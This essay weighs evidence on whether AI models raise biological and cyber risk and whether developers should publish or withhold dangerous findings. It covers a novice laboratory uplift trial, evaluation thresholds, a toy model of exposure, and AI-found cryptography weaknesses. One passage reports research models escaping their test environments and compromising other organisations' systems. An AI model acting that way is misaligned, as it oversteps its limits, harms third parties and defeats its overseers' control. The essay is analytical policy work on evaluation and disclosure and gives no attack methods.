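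Knowledge tests are also becoming too easy for new models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* shows that models went from mostly below expert level on public biology tests in early 2023 to clearly above it, and now get close to perfect scores on most of them. A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a model that makes weapons easier to build from one that only knows a lot of biology.

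### The laboratory trial

The best test of the claim about bottlenecks took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which supplies to use. The five tasks used harmless materials to model the work of producing a virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

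Three of the tasks formed the core of the process, and 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People with AI got quick step-by-step help with routine procedures, but the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact genetic sequences. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see the models as less useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

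The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, because models that had looked impressive on paper did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the laboratory work. But it does not show that the models were useless. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to finish the core tasks, and so few did that the trial lost much of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have hindered people or seriously increased their chances of success.

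The result for growing cells was more awkward for the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor had called this step hard, yet 55% of the novices without AI and 69% of those with AI managed it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Anthropic had reported something similar from a 2024 pilot with only eight people and basic procedures. It saw no benefit from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Some laboratory skills that experts regard as a barrier may be easier to pick up than they think, with or without AI, although nearly everyone failed at other steps.

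The trial also left out much of what the critics consider hardest. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The models tested were more than a year old by December 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial.

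### Which parts of the critics' case have held

The critics' demand for a baseline has held up best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhang's group and Hong's group all included a comparison group with only the internet, which the MIT team had not done. The suspicion that funders were paying for alarming results looks weaker now. Hong's trial received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and from Sentinel Bio, a charity that works to prevent pandemics. Both had a representative on the board that authorised publication, yet the main result was that AI made no significant difference.

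The claim that attackers can get the same help from the internet is now considerably weaker. It was a reasonable reading of the 2024 trials, but it does not fit a rise from 5% to 17% on difficult questions, or from 25% to 63% on a written plan. The claim that laboratory work is a bottleneck still holds up, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI should have asked whether AI helps people obtain materials, which is still largely untested.

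Even a real bottleneck does not make help with planning harmless. Suppose an attack requires a sound plan, materials, successful laboratory work and effective release, and treat the steps as independent:

$$P = p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{materials}} \times p_{\text{lab}} \times p_{\text{release}}$$

If the four steps of an attempt have invented success chances of 20%, 10%, 5% and 20%, the attempt succeeds 2 times in 10,000. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 50% and changes nothing else, it succeeds 5 times in 10,000. The risk is then two and a half times as large, though the critics are right that it stays small, because the other steps are still hard. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the increase means 300 more expected deaths per attempt. The other steps make the gain negligible only if one of them is close to impossible.

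The same calculation suggests that AI may add more risk by helping trained biologists than by helping novices. If a trained biologist has a 50% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a novice has a 5% chance, the same improvement in planning adds ten times as much risk for the biologist. OpenAI's 2024 trial hinted at larger gains for experts, although the experts had the less restricted model. In a 2026 planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, but nobody produced a fully workable plan. Hong's trial recruited only novices, so it cannot show whether experts' gains in planning carry over to laboratory work.

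None of these trials measured how much open-weight models help an attacker who already has closed ones. Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, which supports the critic's reply to the MIT author. If closed models would answer anyway, an attacker gained little by removing the safeguards from an open one. But few of those participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its new filters for dangerous biology. If such filters work, attackers now get less from closed models than they did in early 2025, and an equally capable open-weight model adds more risk than it would have then.

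## Whether secrecy stops defenders from checking claims and preparing

Critics could spot the missing comparison group in the MIT study because the study described its methods. They could not check some of Anthropic's early statements about biological risk in the same way, because these relied on data that outsiders could not see. Advocates of openness can therefore also object that secrecy denies people outside a company the evidence they need to judge whether a danger is real and the time to prepare for it.

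This extends the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which is about releasing weights, not publishing findings. It also combines two arguments, because checking a claim and preparing for an attack require different information. A checker needs the test results and enough of the method to judge them. A hospital's security team needs to know what to fix and how soon, and may not care how a laboratory found the problem.

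### Checking claims of danger and of safety

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026), Holz writes that the most important findings about advanced AI are the hardest for outsiders to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add that the public cannot know what else the companies have not disclosed.

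Holz slightly overstates the point about discovery. Hugging Face was one of the victims, and according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, it had noticed and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI traced the attack to one of its own tests. But noticing a break-in doesn't teach a victim what the model can do or how often such incidents happen.

False reassurance is as hard to detect as a false alarm. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined the safety tests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published for their then-current models. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why these results left o3 below that threshold or what result would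 have put it above.

Companies can also underestimate a model by testing it badly, for instance by withholding a tool that any real user would give it. When other researchers redid some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the model's score on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's tests could not have shown that its model was safe, but did not think the model was dangerous. One reader replied that high thresholds for danger are defensible because current tests are a poor guide to real usefulness. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial partly supports that reply, but outsiders cannot settle the matter until companies explain their thresholds.

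Kapoor has made a similar complaint about a claim that did not involve a dangerous capability. Google said in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody else could tell whether the agents had copied existing software. Publishing that material would have done little harm, but the prompt, code and logs from a successful cyberattack would help an attacker repeat it. This is the main difficulty with demanding that companies publish all their evidence.

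### Preparing for what the tests find

The argument about preparation starts with defences outside the AI model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the malicious part of a scam email is usually the linked web page or the attachment, which the model writing the text is not given. They therefore look to these downstream defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

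This changes the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is pointless to ask whether people can misuse a model, because they always can. They think testers should instead find out what attackers are becoming able to do, so that others can build defences in time. For example, testers could check whether AI can carry out a whole attack, from studying a victim's social media to hiding the traces. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that discovers a danger it cannot fix must then admit to releasing the model anyway. They do not say that testers should publish every method, but an early warning helps defenders, such as email providers, only if it reaches them.

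Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This matters for disclosure. If someone finds a phrase that gets a closed model to explain a weapon, its developer may be able to block the phrase without anyone else needing to know first. If an open-weight model has the same weakness, the developer cannot recall the copies, so other people have to provide the defence and need to know about the weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that a developer cannot remove.

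*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that restricting access to advanced AI gains a few months at most, because competitors and open-weight models soon catch up. It therefore recommends that governments invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever their source. Its proposals include security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, better screening of synthetic biology orders, and extending payments for reported flaws beyond technology companies' products.

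The essay also comes closer than the 2024 paper did to addressing whether findings should be withheld. It recommends that governments build early-warning systems and quickly pass information to those who have to defend themselves. It warns that strict controls could lead to governments deciding what AI research people may share. It cites as a precedent a 1995 American bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

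But passing information to defenders is different from publishing it. To find gaps in defences against biological threats, the essay suggests asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI. If they succeeded, few people would want the recipe published.

### A simple model of exposure

The choice between publishing and withholding can be reduced to three lengths of time. The model below is only an illustration, and none of these authors uses it. Suppose attackers can use a finding as soon as someone publishes it, while defenders need $D$ months to protect themselves. If the finder issues only a warning, defenders have less to go on and need $S$ months, and attackers need $T$ months to make the discovery alone. The time during which attackers can use the finding against unprotected people is then:

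$$E_{\text{publish}} = D \qquad\qquad E_{\text{warn}} = \max(0,\ S - T)$$

A software maker might be able to patch a flaw in one month if given the details, but need 12 months to find and fix it from a vague warning. If attackers would find the flaw on their own in six months, publishing the details leaves people exposed for one month, while secrecy leaves them exposed for six, from month six to month 12. Another weakness might take 60 months to remove, with or without the details, and attackers might need 36 months to find it. In that case, publishing leaves people exposed for 60 months and secrecy for only 24.

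When a warning leaves some exposure, withholding the details is the better choice if $S - D$ is smaller than $T$, meaning that secrecy delays attackers by more than it delays defenders. For the software flaw, secrecy delays defenders by 11 months and attackers by six. In the other example, it does not delay defenders at all.

$S$ is longer when people do not believe a warning. If organisations in the second example spend an extra year arguing about whether the danger is real, $S$ rises to 72 months and the exposure under secrecy rises to 36 months. Evidence that outsiders can check therefore also helps defenders prepare.

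Coordinated disclosure can leave less exposure than either choice. If the finder gives the details only to those who can fix the problem, and nothing leaks, defenders need $D$ months and attackers still need $T$ months, so the exposure is $\max(0,\ D - T)$.

| Example | D | S | T | Publish | Warn only | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Slow replacement | 60 | 60 | 36 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
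| Slow replacement, warning doubted | 60 | 72 | 36 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

The last column depends on the secret staying among the people who need it, which is plausible for one software company but much less plausible for thousands of hospitals. The model also counts every month equally, although a published method may be used by many criminals and an independent discovery by only one state. A warning can also shorten $T$ by revealing to attackers that there is something to find.

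Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, but they admit that it needs many institutions to act together and that the US government is not known for coordinating them well. In the model, slow institutions make $D$ long, which is when publishing the details does the most harm. Investing in resilience would shorten $D$ and make openness safer, but until governments make that investment, their slowness is a reason for caution about publishing.

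### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic publicly announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, but restricted access to the model. To try to give defenders a head start, it let only selected organisations use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Outsiders had some means of checking Anthropic's claim because AISI published its own tests of the model.

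In the May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan called Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They accepted that restricting access might help in the short run, but objected to relying on restricted access while open-weight models were only months behind, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies would remain poorly defended.

The exposure model supports both halves of that view. Suppose attackers would get a comparable AI model after six months, a software maker needs one month to fix a flaw, and a hospital needs 12 months to install the fix. Releasing the AI model to everyone at once leaves the software maker exposed for one month and the hospital for 12. Giving defenders a six-month head start cuts the software maker's exposure to zero but only halves the hospital's, to six months. Extending the head start gets harder as open-weight models improve.

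Anthropic fully disclosed another finding made with the same model, Mythos Preview. An Anthropic researcher working with the model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and told NIST's public mailing list when it released its results. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) called the result very meaningful because HAWK had had a real chance of becoming a standard. Full disclosure was easy to justify because HAWK was still a candidate and users did not yet depend on it.

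### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

A harder case arose when AI found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency said that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some current systems. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, it also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day, but nobody named the affected algorithms.

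Britain's NCSC confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

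On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They still named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. But they recommended the existing post-quantum standards as a fix, because those rely on different mathematics.

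A known fix is a good reason to withhold the attack method, because organisations can start replacing their old cryptography without knowing how the attack works. Replacement is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement, while the NCSC's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, about 49 months. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers would need 12 months to find the weaknesses on their own. Publishing the method would expose the companies for seven months and the slower organisations for 49. If the method were withheld and everyone acted on a warning immediately, the companies would not be exposed and the slower organisations would be exposed for 37 months. Publishing would be better for the slower organisations only if the lack of detail delayed them by more than a year.

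The value of $T$ is uncertain. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do the same. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good defence of the research, but it also implies that secrecy will not last. The exact discovery dates would help outsiders estimate how long it might last. Old secrets will remain at risk even after exposure ends. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and new cryptography cannot protect those copies.

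Refusing to name the affected algorithms is harder to defend than withholding the method, because defenders had to guess what to replace first. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found the official advice frustratingly hard to interpret. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he worked backwards from the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, commonly used to secure internet connections, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and suggested that RSA, an older method, might do as a stopgap. But the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Anyone who could not switch to post-quantum cryptography at once had no way to tell whether RSA was safe in the meantime.

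Valsorda's inference may also be wrong. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), named after one of these curves, collects evidence for the inference but also includes an objection to it. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi argues that because the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, the curve's absence from the new advice was weak evidence of a break. If Valsorda is right, though, capable attackers could have worked out the target from the same public document, and the silence mainly kept ordinary defenders uncertain.

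That uncertainty did harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls panic an expensive way to carry out major computer upgrades. He wanted officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

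People still acted despite the secrecy. Google, for example, plans that from March 2027 its Chrome browser will no longer trust P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites. The problem was judging how much to do. The two companies brought their plans forward by years, while the NCSC, which also knew of the discovery, kept its existing timetable. Both decisions may be sensible for organisations with different resources, but outsiders could not check the reasons for either.

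### Confidential checks by outsiders

Anthropic had handled another cryptographic result differently that same week. It showed draft papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published the most important ones in full on 30 November. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that the attack did not work at practical key sizes. The outside group also stated that there was no short-term danger. Publishing was much safer than it would have been for the other discovery, but the same sequence could work for both. Trusted experts would check the result and say publicly how serious it is, and the method could be published later if necessary.

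CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that 21 cryptographers have formed a group to advise on responsible disclosure and communication with affected parties. Such a group could have said whether RSA was a reasonable stopgap without explaining the attack.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for this approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that many details about advanced AI are legitimately confidential, that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway, and that the public is right to distrust companies that check their own work. They therefore want independent auditors to examine private records and models, talk to staff, give full reports to company boards and in some cases regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. Confidential auditing appeals to people on both sides of the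 debate. The co-authors include Bommasani, from the 2024 paper, and Dreksler, who helped write Seger and colleagues' argument for keeping some models closed, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

How reliable an audit is depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI, and the second-lowest for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend on the companies that pay them.

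In an August 2026 pilot, Brundage's organisation, AVERI, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google the results confidentially and that nobody published a safety score. AVERI had to trust Google at some points in the process. Such a test can help a company find out whether its model is safe, but the public learns little unless the auditor can also announce a conclusion.

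Even a perfect audit mainly helps people check claims. It can establish that a danger is real without telling a hospital which machine to update. To help defenders prepare, advocates of openness have proposed a system closer to coordinated disclosure in computer security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, including Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a way to send each report to all the developers and other parties it may affect, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. This system would not require anyone to publish a dangerous method before defenders had a chance to act.
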